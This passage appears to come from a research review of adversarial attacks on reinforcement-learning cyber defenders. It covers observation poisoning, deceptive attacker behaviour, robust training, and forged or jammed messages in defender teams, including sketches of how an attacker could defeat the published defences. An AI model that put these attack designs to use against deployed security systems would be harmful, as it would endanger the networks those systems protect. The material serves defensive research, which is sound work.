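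The attack still worked against both algorithms in both setups. A significant share of attacks ended with the critical server compromised or with fewer nodes preserved. The surrogate was always a DDQN agent, so the attack's success against A3C shows that it transfers between quite different learning algorithms. Surrogates had also worked in the 2018 experiments, where they were only slightly less effective than direct access to the model. Han and colleagues conclude that keeping the defender's model secret is not effective protection.

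The attacker had some help choosing its nodes, however. The experimenters compiled the short lists by first running the attack with no limit on the choice of nodes and counting which ones the attacker picked most often. The lists differed between the DDQN and A3C defenders even though the surrogate was the same, which suggests that they were based on trial runs against each defender. A real intruder would have to choose its nodes without trial runs on the target.

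Attacks were generally more effective in the second setup, where the attacker saw 51 nodes. Han and colleagues explain that a surrogate trained on more of the network is likely to resemble the real defender more closely. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that effect because the second setup was already harder for the defender, which preserved ten fewer nodes there without tampering.

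More false readings per step did not always do more damage. With six nodes available for false positives, one false positive and one false negative per step hurt the defender more than two of each. Han and colleagues attribute this to the number of training steps affected. Their explanation is brief, but the attacker probably runs out of nodes. Once the defender has isolated a clean node by mistake, that node is little use as a decoy, so six nodes last about six steps at one false positive per step and about three steps at two. With eight nodes available, two of each per step was the strongest attack in the study.

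### Chosen errors and random errors

The damage depended more on which readings were false than on how many. In the 2019 experiments, the defender's results hardly changed when the detection system missed up to a quarter of compromises, and falsifying readings at random was less effective than choosing them. But the defender could lose the server when an attacker hid the compromise of two particular nodes and raised false alarms on a few others.

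Random errors can be more harmful than this. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) tested single defenders in a simulator that represents an intrusion as a graph of attack steps. At each time step, every observable attack step had a 1 per cent chance of a wrong reading, either a false positive or a false negative. In the networks used for training, this produced about three false positives per time step.

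| Defender | Return with accurate readings | Return with 1% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on accurate readings | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Trained with random errors | −9,614 | −60,355 |
| Fixed rule: respond to every alert | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| No action | −81,009 | −81,336 |

Training with errors raised the score by about 2,100 points under noise and lowered it by about 3,100 when the readings were accurate. One reason these defenders suffered more than Han and colleagues' may be that their mistakes lasted. Han and colleagues' defender can reconnect a node it isolated by mistake. Nyberg and colleagues' defender can choose only defences it has not yet used, and it is penalised at every step for all those in force. An attacker would not need a surrogate against a defender like this, because false alarms anywhere would be enough. The 1 per cent rate is also lower than the false positive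 rate of 3.3 per cent that Nyberg and colleagues estimated in the emulated network on which the simulator is modelled, when simulated users were active.

### Undoing the attacker's changes

In 2018, Han and colleagues tried a simple defence against an attacker that steered the defender away from its best actions. Whenever the defender earned a positive reward for an action it had chosen deliberately, they raised the reward by 5 per cent. This made training much less vulnerable on the 32-node network, but it did not work well on the larger one.

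Their 2019 replacement, the inversion defence, reverses the attacker's search. The attacker looks for changes to a reading that make the defender's best action look worst, so the defender looks for changes to the reading it received that make its currently preferred action look best. It then trains on the corrected reading, either alone or alongside the original.

In a hypothetical network of three nodes, only A is compromised. The attacker hides this and raises a false alarm on C, but isolating A remains the defender's preferred action by a narrow margin. The values below are invented for illustration.

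| Reading | A | B | C | Value of isolating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| What the defender receives | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Trial: mark A as compromised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Trial: mark B as compromised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trial: mark C as clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The defender assumes one false reading of each kind. Among the nodes reported clean, marking A as compromised raises the value most, so the defender treats A as the false negative. C is the only node reported compromised, so it must be the false positive. Correcting both readings recovers the true state.

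Han and colleagues tested this in the second setup against their strongest attack, with the attacker falsifying two readings of each kind per step. The share of runs in which the attacker took the critical server fell from almost 100 per cent to under 30 per cent on average. Because the defender does not know how many readings the attacker falsifies, Han and colleagues repeated the test with the defender assuming one, two or three of each kind.

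They also ran the defence with no attack under way. In most cases, the defender still learned the best response, and the DDQN defenders that fell short preserved only one node fewer. This is better than one would expect from the method's design. The published procedure picks the highest-scoring changes without checking whether any are needed, so with no attacker it falsifies readings itself. Those changes favour the action the defender already prefers, which may be why they do little harm.

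The main drawback was that training slowed significantly, because the defender had to try all 100 nodes for every experience, while the attacker tried at most the ten on its lists. Han and colleagues suggest searching only the nodes whose readings matter most.

### Attacking the correction

The search starts from the action that the defender prefers after the tampering. In the example, that was still the right action. If the false alarm instead made isolating C look best, the defender would look for changes that support isolating C. It might mark C's neighbour B as compromised, which would take the reading further from the truth. The attack only lowers the value of the right action, which can do damage even when that action still looks best, but sometimes another action will overtake it. The server losses that remained under the defence may include such cases, but the published results do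 not separate them.

Corrupted value estimates make this worse. The defender corrects its readings using its own Q-values, then updates the Q-values from the corrected readings. If it already overrates a bad action, the correction will produce readings that make the action look justified, and training on them will strengthen the error. The attacker also has an early advantage because its surrogate is fully trained before the poisoning begins, while the defender's estimates are close to random in its first episodes. Han and colleagues reported no trials in which the defence was switched on after poisoning had already affected the defender's training. A defender could run the search with a frozen set of Q-values learned from clean data, which later poisoning could not alter, but those values would become outdated as the network changed.

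An attacker who knows about the defence could also simulate the correction with the surrogate used to choose the false readings, then keep the readings that leave the most harmful corrected state. With eight candidate nodes for false positives and two for false negatives, there are only 28 ways to choose two of each, so the attacker could try them all. The simulation would be imperfect because the surrogate covers 51 nodes and the defender searches 100, but the strong transfer between surrogates and defenders suggests that it would often be close enough.

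The 2018 paper warned that many defences fail against attackers who know about them, and left attacks on a defended model to future work. The attacker in the 2019 tests did not account for the correction. The reduction to under 30 per cent is therefore good evidence that the correction works against this attack, but only weak evidence that it would work against an attacker who adapts. Related research has the same limit. According to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), training against known adversaries is a sufficient defence against known attacks, which gives no assurance about new ones. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a more formal method related to inversion, in which the agent infers what the true rewards could have been from the poisoned ones. The method assumes that the attacker changes the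 rewards as little as possible to force a chosen policy, so an attacker willing to make larger changes might defeat it.

### Follow-up work, and the step to a team

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, reused the false-reading attack on a network of 32 hosts and 48 links. They replaced the scripted attacker with one that learned, saw the whole network and had full access to the defender's model. There was again one defender, which used either DDQN or NEC2DQN, a variant that relies at first on a memory of successful actions. The attacker used the other algorithm. Each combination played ten games at each of three lengths.

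| Defender | Maximum turns | Wins without tampering | Wins with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 5,000 | 7 | 7 |
| DDQN | 50,000 | 3 | 1 |
| DDQN | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |
| NEC2DQN | 5,000 | 7 | 8 |
| NEC2DQN | 50,000 | 6 | 6 |
| NEC2DQN | 500,000 | 3 | 3 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that DDQN is the more vulnerable of the two defenders, but the samples are small. At the two longer game lengths, the DDQN defender's wins fell from eight in 20 to two in 20. If the games were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 15 comparisons. The 5,000-turn results are even less reliable because the tables list the same ten game durations for both defenders under tampering, which looks like a copying error. The experiment did not include the inversion defence.

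General research on poisoning has reduced what the attacker needs to know. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes an attack that runs while the agent is learning and works even if the attacker does not know how the environment responds to actions.

No published experiment appears to have repeated Han and colleagues' poisoning on a team of defenders. The closest work on teams deals with errors that no attacker chose. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) notes that the five defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 already receive false positives and false negatives. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) found that, on small networks, defenders that learned what to tell each other coped better with false alarms caused by ordinary users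 than a team trained with the established method QMIX. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an extra check before disruptive actions cannot increase the rate of mistaken disruptive actions under normal conditions, but notes that this is not a worst-case guarantee when an attacker manipulates the data or poisons training.

In a team of defenders that share a critic, as in Silva's system, a false alert in one subnet could distort what the defenders of other subnets learn, because the critic's estimates shape every policy's updates. Inversion would be quicker for each defender, since one that watches a single subnet has only 32 alert flags to try. But the defender would be searching for the changes that best justify its own preferred action, when whether that action is good or bad may depend on what its teammates are doing.

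False negatives could also harm a team more in CAGE Challenge 4 than in Han and colleagues' network, where a hidden node shows up again at the next step unless the attacker hides it again. CAGE Challenge 4 does not keep alerts after reporting them, so if an attacker suppresses one, the defender will not learn of the intrusion until something else sets off another alert.

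## Misleading a defender through ordinary behaviour on the network

Han and colleagues let their attacker rewrite the defender's readings, which a real intruder might not be able to do. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, argue in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) that such an attacker would have to tamper with network traffic and client logs, which cryptography can prevent. They add that an attacker with that much control would not start by manipulating the defender's policy. They consider it more realistic for an attacker to manipulate the policy indirectly, through its activity on hosts it has already compromised.

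### What cryptography protects

Cryptography protects log messages on their way to the defender. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies a standard that lets the recipient check who sent each message, whether anyone altered or replayed it, and whether any messages are missing. An intruder who controls only the connection between a host and the log server cannot forge an alert undetected.

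An intruder who controls a host can forge its log entries, because the host will sign whatever the intruder writes. Schneier and Kelsey concluded in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes over a machine, but their scheme protects the earlier ones. The machine starts with a secret key, A₀, that it shares with a trusted computer. It uses key Aⱼ to authenticate entry j, computes the next key as Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ. Because the hash is practically impossible to reverse, an intruder who arrives after entry t finds Aₜ₊₁ but cannot recover the earlier keys, and the trusted computer will detect any change to an old entry when it checks the log. The intruder can still use Aₜ₊₁ to authenticate any number of false new entries.

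Newer systems have the same limit. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that signs each record inside the operating system as soon as it is created, so that an attacker has almost no time to alter the evidence of a break-in. The guarantee covers only records made before the attacker gains administrator rights. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states the same limit for audit trails anchored on a blockchain. Copying every record to another machine doesn't solve the problem of omissions either, because a remote log service cannot detect records that a compromised device suppresses before sending them (*Accountability of Things*, 2023).

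The argument therefore holds for records from clean hosts and from sensors that the attacker can't reach, but not for records from compromised hosts. Protected logs would make Han and colleagues' false alarms much harder to produce, but would do little to stop an attacker from hiding compromises on machines it already controls. Recent work on detecting anomalies in logs mostly doesn't address this question. *NLLog* (2026) and *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) both assume that nobody tampers with log collection.

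### Choosing an observation and producing it

Molina-Markham and colleagues built FARLAND, a framework for training and testing network defenders, partly to study indirect manipulation. It can simulate a network or emulate one with real programs running in containers. Besides the attacker and the defender, it models ordinary users, whose file transfers, web requests and remote logins keep the defender from learning to react to all activity. A traditional attacker in FARLAND uses known techniques to reach a goal such as stealing a file. A deceptive attacker tries to lower the defender's performance or induce a particular response. It can do this with variants of the same techniques or with actions that resemble those of ordinary users.

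The deceptive attacker first looks for the target observation, ô, that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ], the expected discounted sum of its own rewards r̂ₜ when the defender acts according to π(a | ô). Molina-Markham and colleagues suggest finding ô by adapting existing attacks on agents that learn from images. An attacker who can edit images could feed ô directly to the agent, but on a network the attacker still has to find behaviour that causes the sensors to produce ô.

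FARLAND's designers treat that search as an inference problem. A generative program simulates the network with random choices, so each run produces a different trace, x, of what happened. Running the program forward shows which observations tend to follow from a given behaviour. The attacker needs the reverse, p(x | ô), the probability of each trace given the target observation, ô. Probabilistic programming software can approximate it. Suppose one course of action leads to the target in 30 runs out of 100 and another in 5, and the program tries both equally often. Given the target, the first course is six times as likely as the second, so the attacker would choose it. The answer can only be as good as the attacker's model of the network and its sensors.

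In FARLAND's emulated networks, the attacker can also replace programs on a compromised host so that, for example, a user's file transfer fails. The record of the failure is accurate, but the attack is close to direct manipulation because an intruder who can replace the transfer program could probably replace the logging program too. FARLAND can avoid relying on the hosts' own logs by collecting data with a monitor that runs beneath them. A company could do the same for its virtual machines, but not easily for every laptop.

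### The ten-node experiment

Molina-Markham and colleagues tested a single defender on a network of ten nodes. The attacker tried to find and steal a valuable file. At each step, the defender could isolate a host or move it to a new or existing decoy network. It observed counts of file transfers, web requests, remote logins, scans and various failures. The defender received a higher reward for trapping the attacker in a decoy network than for isolating it, and a penalty for moving or isolating hosts that were behaving normally. An episode ended when the attacker stole either the real file or a fake one, or after 100 steps.

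The experimenters first trained defenders against a traditional attacker, using three algorithms with various learning rates. With all three, the attacker usually stole a file, but some defenders learned to make sure it was a fake one. The best of these used APEX-DQN, a version of the deep Q-network that gathers experience in parallel, and its average reward approached 1. One of the PPO defenders learned a poor policy and let the attacker steal the real file most of the time.

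They then trained the APEX-DQN defender again with the same settings, but the attacker now mixed in actions resembling normal use. This time the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real file in most episodes.

This evidence is limited to one small network, one type of attack and, in the deceptive case, one algorithm. The results appear as plots, without a number for how often the attacker succeeded, and *Network Defense is Not a Game*, a companion paper, calls the experiments "initial". It is also unclear how the attacker chose its extra actions. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, notes that FARLAND does not implement the deceptive attacker its designers describe. The extra activity may simply have made the theft harder to recognise. Comparing it with the same amount of user-like activity chosen at random would help settle this.

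The plots describe the attack as poisoning, but the defender was trained and scored against the same deceptive attacker. Its poor performance could therefore mean that it failed to learn a hard task rather than that it learned a corrupted policy. To demonstrate poisoning, the experimenters would have to show that this defender also does badly against the traditional attacker.

Running such experiments on emulated networks would be slow. Training took about 120,000 episodes, and an emulated episode with ten nodes averages ten minutes, so running the episodes one after another would take more than two years.

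### An attacker trained against a fixed defender

Meijer's master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh concerns evasion and provides clearer numbers. It follows *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which trained attackers against fixed opponents in simulated two-player games. Those attackers won by producing natural observations that disrupted the opponent's policy, without becoming generally strong players.

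Meijer used CybORG with the network from the second CAGE challenge, which has 13 hosts and one defender. Meijer trained the defender with PPO for 4 million steps against the challenge's two scripted attackers. B-line takes the most direct route to a critical server, while Meander explores each subnet on the way. An earlier version of the defender chose Restore in nearly half its steps, so Meijer raised the penalty for that action from 1 to 5. The final defender would have placed around twelfth in the original challenge.

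The attacker could not inspect the defender's weights or directly alter its observations. It could only act on the network, and invalid actions, such as exploiting a host before scanning it, had no effect in the simulator and incurred a small penalty. There was no numerical limit on how much the attacker's actions could change the defender's observations.

Training the attacker took two stages. It first trained for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored the network, and learned to take the critical server offline within 25 steps. This version could not get beyond the first subnet against the trained defender. A further 2 million steps of training against that defender produced the final attacker. Meijer tested it and three other attackers over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

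| Attacker | Average return for the defender | Episodes in which the attacker gained full control of the server | Episodes in which the defender kept the server online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

With 150 steps per episode, the defender kept the server online in only 49.4 per cent of episodes, often by restoring it in the same step in which the attacker tried to take it offline. This depends on the simulator always letting the defender act first. *SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in using reinforcement learning for security, treats this fixed order as an assumption that may fail in deployment, so the 59.4 per cent may overstate how well the defender would do there.

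Some of the attacker's success came from deception. When it already held a machine in the enterprise subnet, it sometimes went back and escalated its privileges on an ordinary user's machine. The defender tended to respond there, which gave the attacker another step to advance towards the server. This would be pointless without a defender watching, so it counts as misleading behaviour. But the attacker also learned to reach the server from any of several enterprise machines, which would be useful against any defender. The scripted attackers always used the same machine. Meijer does not separate the two effects and says that deceptive actions were hard to tell from mistakes during training. About 7 per cent of the final attacker's actions were invalid.

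In some training runs, the attacker also lowered the defender's return without getting near the server. It kept compromising the same host and the defender kept restoring it, much like a denial-of-service attack. Meijer changed the attacker's reward to discourage this because the goal was to disrupt the server, though a real intruder might be satisfied with keeping the defender busy in this way.

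The attacker needed two million steps of practice, or about 20,000 full episodes, all against the same defender and on the same network it would later attack. Meijer imagines a defender sold as a finished product, which an attacker could presumably buy and practise on, but the attacker would still need a good replica of the victim's network. The thesis did not test the attack on other networks or against other defenders, such as the challenge's winning entry.

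A team might be harder to divert in this way. A single defender takes one action at a time, so each response in the user subnet delays its response elsewhere. In CAGE Challenge 4, activity in one defender's subnet does not use up another defender's turn, although the defender that watches three subnets could still be diverted from one to another.

### Optimising for the worst observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) gives a standard way to state what a robust defender should achieve. For each true state s, it defines a set B(s) of observations that an attacker could show the defender. The attacker's rule ν picks one of them, ν(s), and the defender acts on it. The network still changes according to the true state. The defender then looks for the policy with the best return against the most harmful choice of ν:

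max over π, min over ν with ν(s) ∈ B(s), of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where aₜ is drawn from π(· | ν(sₜ)).

Training a defender to withstand manipulated observations is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training an attacker against a fixed defender and training the defender against a fixed attacker. It also notes that there may be no optimal stationary policy, meaning one that applies the same rule to the current observation at every step.

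The answer also depends on B(s). In the earlier example, with 20 of 1,000 hosts compromised, restoring every host with an alert led to a penalty of about 121, compared with 200 for doing nothing. Suppose the attacker can change any nine alert flags. Hiding an alert on a compromised host replaces a penalty of 1 for restoring it with a penalty of 10 for missing it. Nine hidden alerts therefore add 81, bringing the total to about 202, slightly worse than doing nothing. If the attacker can only add false alerts on clean hosts, each one adds just 1, and the attacker needs 79 to have the same effect.

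A defender designed for the wrong set could therefore ignore useful alerts or trust bad ones. Signing logs does not protect against the most damaging changes in the example, because those changes happen on compromised hosts.

The formula fits direct manipulation better than indirect manipulation. In it, choosing ν(s) does not change the true state, but an attacker that misleads through its behaviour changes the network and spends time doing so. When Meijer's attacker returned to a user's machine, it gave up a step it could have used elsewhere. A game in which both sides act on the same network accounts for this lost time. The worst case is then taken over the attacker's possible behaviour, and B(s) contains only what that behaviour can produce.

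### Which changes to a log are possible

For images, B(s) usually contains every image within a small distance of the original. The distance might be the largest change to any pixel, or the total change over the whole episode, as in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025). Everything in this set is a valid image, and a person would see the same scene in all of them.

Logs cannot be changed imperceptibly the way images can. *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data* (2020) notes that log data is more discrete than images and, instead of using small perturbations, generates whole log lines that a detector will classify as harmless. Small numerical changes can also matter a great deal, since one extra administrator login may be the only sign of an intrusion.

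Many changes to a defender's input are numerically possible but could never occur on a network. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of packets that break TCP/IP rules. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that up to 82 per cent of the examples from leading attack algorithms broke such constraints in network intrusion and phishing data. Enforcing the constraints raised the accuracy of the attacked models by up to 34 per cent. According to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the relations between measurements also have to hold, so checking each measurement separately is not enough.

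An attacker may be unable to produce a set of measurements even if it is consistent. Translating a desired change in a detector's inputs back into real packets is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that this problem usually prevents attackers from applying gradient-based methods directly. FARLAND's generative programs are one approach to it. Meijer's attacker avoids it by learning which actions work instead of computing a target observation.

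*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out general conditions for a realistic attack. Under these conditions, an intruder on a network must be able to change its activity in the way the attack requires, and the intrusion must still work afterwards. An analyst must also find the activity plausible, and the effect must survive any filtering of the logs before they reach the model. Some of these conditions are hard to express as a formula. Plausibility, for instance, typically needs a person to check it.

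These conditions make B(s) smaller than the sets used for images, but in other ways it is larger. An intruder may be able to generate a lot of harmless activity with little effort. *NLLog* represents each session as a weighted average of its log events, so an attacker can hide suspicious events by surrounding them with ordinary ones. This may be a large change by any numerical distance, even though the attacker has not altered any records. In tests of the detector, this padding was a stronger practical threat than contaminating the data used to retrain it.

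### Defences tried so far

Neither Molina-Markham and colleagues nor Meijer tested a defence. Han and colleagues did, but against false readings fed directly to the defender. A common defence elsewhere is to train the policy to respond similarly to similar observations. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the upper bound on performance lost under attack depends on how consistent these responses are. This approach suits a camera image with a little noise. A network defender, however, often has to change its response because of a single alert. Training it to treat observations with and without that alert alike would make it slower to react to real intrusions.

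Methods that certify a minimum return, such as those in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), also need someone to specify the allowed perturbations first. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can act outside that set.

*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) is the closest test of a defence against indirect manipulation. It used a single defender that had learned to allocate inspections so that the queue of alerts in a security operations centre did not overwhelm the analysts. The experimenters trained an attacker to generate alerts at the times that would hurt this defender most. To their surprise, the defender coped well. They then found an attacker policy that overwhelmed it by exploiting the assumptions behind its model.

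They retrained the defender on episodes with this attacker, using double oracle, a method that alternates between finding a strong attacker and training the defender to withstand it. The retrained defender withstood the attacker, and a further search found no other harmful policy. But the first search had also found nothing harmful until the experimenters questioned the model's assumptions, so the second result is reassuring only for the kinds of attacker the search could represent.

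## False messages and compromised members in a team of defenders

Meijer's attacker had to mislead a single defender through its sensors. In a team, an attacker can also alter messages in transit or send false ones from a captured defender. *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo's 2023 survey of attacks on multi-agent learning (not the 2026 review with the same short title), calls the first communication perturbation and the second malicious communications.

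Signing messages protects the defenders against forged ones, although an attacker can still block messages. A captured defender can sign false messages because it holds a valid key, just as a compromised host does when it signs its logs.

### How defenders learn what to send

In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah trained teams of defenders in CybORG to send warnings to their teammates. Each subnet has its own defender, which observes only the hosts in that subnet. It receives four bits per host, two for recent hostile activity, such as a port scan, and two for the host's current condition. A scripted attacker starts among the users' machines and works towards a critical server, so the defender nearest the server would benefit from knowing what the others have noticed.

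The defenders learn what their messages mean through a training algorithm called differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). Each defender has a neural network that estimates the value of each action and produces a message. During training, the message is a real number that goes straight into the other defenders' networks at the next step, so the algorithm can calculate how a slightly higher number would have changed the receiver's error and adjust the sender's weights to reduce that error. With trial and error alone, the sender would have only the team's reward to learn from and would take much longer to find a useful code. After training, the system rounds each message to a single bit and sends nothing when the bit is 0.

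A message also allows a defender to use Analyse, an action that examines a host for signs of intrusion. Because Analyse uses a lot of resources, a defender can choose it only after detecting a threat in its own subnet or receiving a message. If the defender of the users' subnet detects a scan and sends a 1, the server's defender can start analysing its hosts at the next step, even if it has had no alerts of its own.

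Contractor and colleagues compared these teams with teams trained by QMIX, which uses information about the whole network during training. Defenders in the QMIX teams send no messages. In the last three tests in the table, defenders could also block traffic between subnets, and messages could unlock the Analyse action.

| Test | Return with messages (DIAL) | Return without messages (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|
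| Small network, 95% of threats detected | −4.9 | −4.2 |
| Small network, 50% detected | −8.2 | −7.3 |
| Small network, 50% detected, messages unlock Analyse | −6.4 | −7.1 |
| Small network with blocking | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Small network with blocking and ordinary users | −18.4 | −32.7 |
| Large network with blocking | −26.4 | −43.4 |

The communicating DIAL team did slightly worse than the QMIX team until messages could unlock Analyse. QMIX defenders receive no messages, so presumably only their own alerts could unlock it for them. Some of DIAL's later gain may therefore come from easier access to Analyse rather than the information in the bit. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so comparing DIAL teams with and without messages would be a cleaner test. Contractor's 2024 thesis, which has the same title as the 2025 paper, includes a silent DIAL team among its baselines, but the paper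 compares DIAL only with QMIX. In the simpler tests, the defenders used the bit to warn of port scans in another subnet, but they never settled on a consistent code. Longer messages did not improve the results.

Contractor and colleagues did not test false messages, but their design suggests that a forged 1 would let a defender analyse hosts when there is nothing to find. Each unnecessary Analyse carries a penalty of 0.5 points. If forged messages prompted an unnecessary Analyse at every step of a 30-step episode, a single defender would lose 15 points, about four times the whole team's average loss of 3.6 on the small network with blocking. A trained defender might not respond every time.

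Blocking a message could do more harm. When a defender's own sensors miss an intrusion, which happens half the time in the harder tests, only a team-mate's warning makes Analyse available. If the attacker jams the channel, the defender cannot investigate even if its policy would favour doing so. It also cannot detect the jamming, because its team-mates send nothing when all is well.

### Defenders on machines that the attacker can capture

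A regular signal that a defender is still working would remove this ambiguity. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence built around such a signal, for a setting where the attacker can remove defenders. It uses the third CAGE challenge, where 18 drones provide a wireless network for people on the ground after a disaster. Every drone left the factory with dormant malware. At each step, the malware has a 5 per cent chance of activating on a random drone, deleting its defender and taking control of it. The malware can then attack neighbouring drones, flood the network with traffic, block connections or intercept messages.

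Each drone can broadcast 16 bits per step to the drones within range. In the hand-written protocol, a healthy defender uses five of these bits to broadcast its drone's identity number, the "canary". When a drone's canary stops, its neighbours treat it as taken over by the malware and broadcast its number in another five bits, the "whistle", which other drones pass on. One more bit distinguishes an original whistle from a repeated one. The defenders then usually block traffic to the silent drone, try to retake it, which works 75 per cent of the time, and finally unblock it.

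The team loses a point whenever a user's message fails, so the worst possible return over 500 steps is −9,000.

| Team | Average return |
|---|---|
| No action | −8,292 |
| Learned with PPO, no messages | −7,618 |
| Learned with PPO, each defender broadcasts its action | −6,745 |
| Hand-written protocol on all 18 drones | −1,578 |
| Protocol on 7 drones, learned policy on 11 | −1,488 |
| No malware | −355 |

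To reach the best score, Hicks and colleagues had to introduce the learned defenders gradually into a team that already ran the protocol, and add a flag to the defenders' observations for each neighbour that seemed to need repair. The protocol's code computed these flags from the canaries and whistles. The mixed team beat the protocol alone by 90 points over 1,000 episodes each, a small but probably real advantage. Performance declined with more than 14 learned defenders.

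The protocol judges neighbours only by their messages, so it relies on malware not broadcasting the captured drone's canary. Identity numbers are not secret, so malware could hide the takeover by continuing the broadcasts. False whistles could also make the defenders waste effort on healthy drones. A single whistle puts a drone on the repair list, and each attempt to retake one uses 10 units of bandwidth on every drone along the route. Each drone can carry only 100 units per step, so ten attempts routed through it in one step would leave no bandwidth for users. False whistles would also mislead the learned defenders by setting their repair flags.

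None of the malware's six strategies includes forging canaries or whistles, so the scores measure how well the protocol copes with lost defenders, not dishonest ones. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to turn such protocols against their users and suggest training communication under attack. Signatures would help only a little. Only five of the 16 bits are unused, and a random guess at a five-bit signature would succeed once in 32 attempts. Malware on a captured drone could also sign messages with the drone's own key.

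### Finding the most damaging message to alter

An attacker that can alter only a few messages has to choose them well. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied this choice for an attacker that changes the messages received by one victim at a time. The attacker knows the victim's weights. It defines a loss, L, which rises as the victim becomes more likely to choose a bad action, and calculates how steeply L changes with each number the victim receives. These slopes make up the Jacobian. To score the message from team-mate j to victim i, the attacker adds up the sizes of the slopes for the numbers in that message:

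P(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂mⱼₖ|, where mⱼₖ is the k-th number in the message from j.

Suppose a victim receives two numbers from each of three team-mates, A, B and C. The slopes are 0.1 and −0.2 for A's message, 0.9 and 0.4 for B's, and −0.3 and 0.1 for C's. Adding their absolute values gives scores of 0.3, 1.3 and 0.4, so an attacker that can alter one message chooses B's. It repeats the calculation for every agent and picks as its victim the one with the highest total over the messages it would alter. It attacks only at steps when that total exceeds a threshold it has set. With a threshold of 1, it would attack at this step, but would wait if B's score fell to 0.6.

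Standen and colleagues also changed the attacker's goal. Earlier attacks tried to make the victim choose a different action, which may be nearly as good as the original. If a defender values Restore at 5, Analyse at 4.8 and waiting at 1, switching from Restore to Analyse lowers the value by only 0.2. One of the new loss functions targets the lowest-valued action, here waiting, although that switch is harder to cause. The other weights each action by how much worse it is than the best, so waiting would receive about 95 per cent of the weight (4 / 4.2) and Analyse the rest.

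They tested the attack in a simple navigation game, two versions of a predator-prey game, and two versions of a traffic junction where cars have to avoid collisions. None of these is a network-defence task. The agents either shared their full observations or used a learned message code. In half of the 30 scenarios, the full attack did more damage than any of the baselines, by an average of 42 per cent. The baselines included choosing messages at random and six earlier methods for timing an attack. Ranking the messages was the most dependable part of the attack, matching or beating random choice against every system. The new loss functions helped in most environments, but the older loss worked better in one version of the predator-prey game.

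Some teams scored higher under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that those agents had not learned accurate values. An attacker that relies on a victim's poor value estimates may push the victim towards a better action than it would otherwise have chosen.

The method could apply fairly directly to Contractor and colleagues' defenders, which also learn values for their actions and exchange messages at every step. But slopes describe small changes, and a one-bit message, like an alert flag, can only be flipped. Ranking also matters less when messages are short, because an attacker with a copy of the victim's policy could try all 255 alternatives to an eight-bit message in CAGE Challenge 4. The bigger obstacle is that the attacker needs every defender's weights and current observation to compare victims, and an intruder with that much access could probably disable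 the defenders outright. Standen and colleagues chose such a strong attacker to measure the worst case.

### One compromised member

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, used general benchmarks to measure how much damage one captured agent can do. The attacker controlled one agent in a team of two or three and disrupted the team through that agent's actions, not its messages. The most damaging attack interfered at the steps when the agent most strongly preferred one action over the others. It lowered the team's reward by 33 per cent in a game where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, by 85 to 87 per cent in a game of deceiving an opponent, and by up to 89.6 per cent in a three-against-three battle in the strategy video game StarCraft II.

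These figures combine two kinds of damage, since a captured agent stops doing its share of the work and may also confuse the others. Liu and colleagues did not compare the results with those of a team that had one idle member, which would have helped to separate the two. Their replays suggest that the lost work accounts for much of the damage. In most of the StarCraft attacks, the captured unit ran away while its two team-mates fought three opponents. The captured unit sometimes lured a team-mate into a fight before running away, but only in the attack designed to change the team-mates' behaviour.

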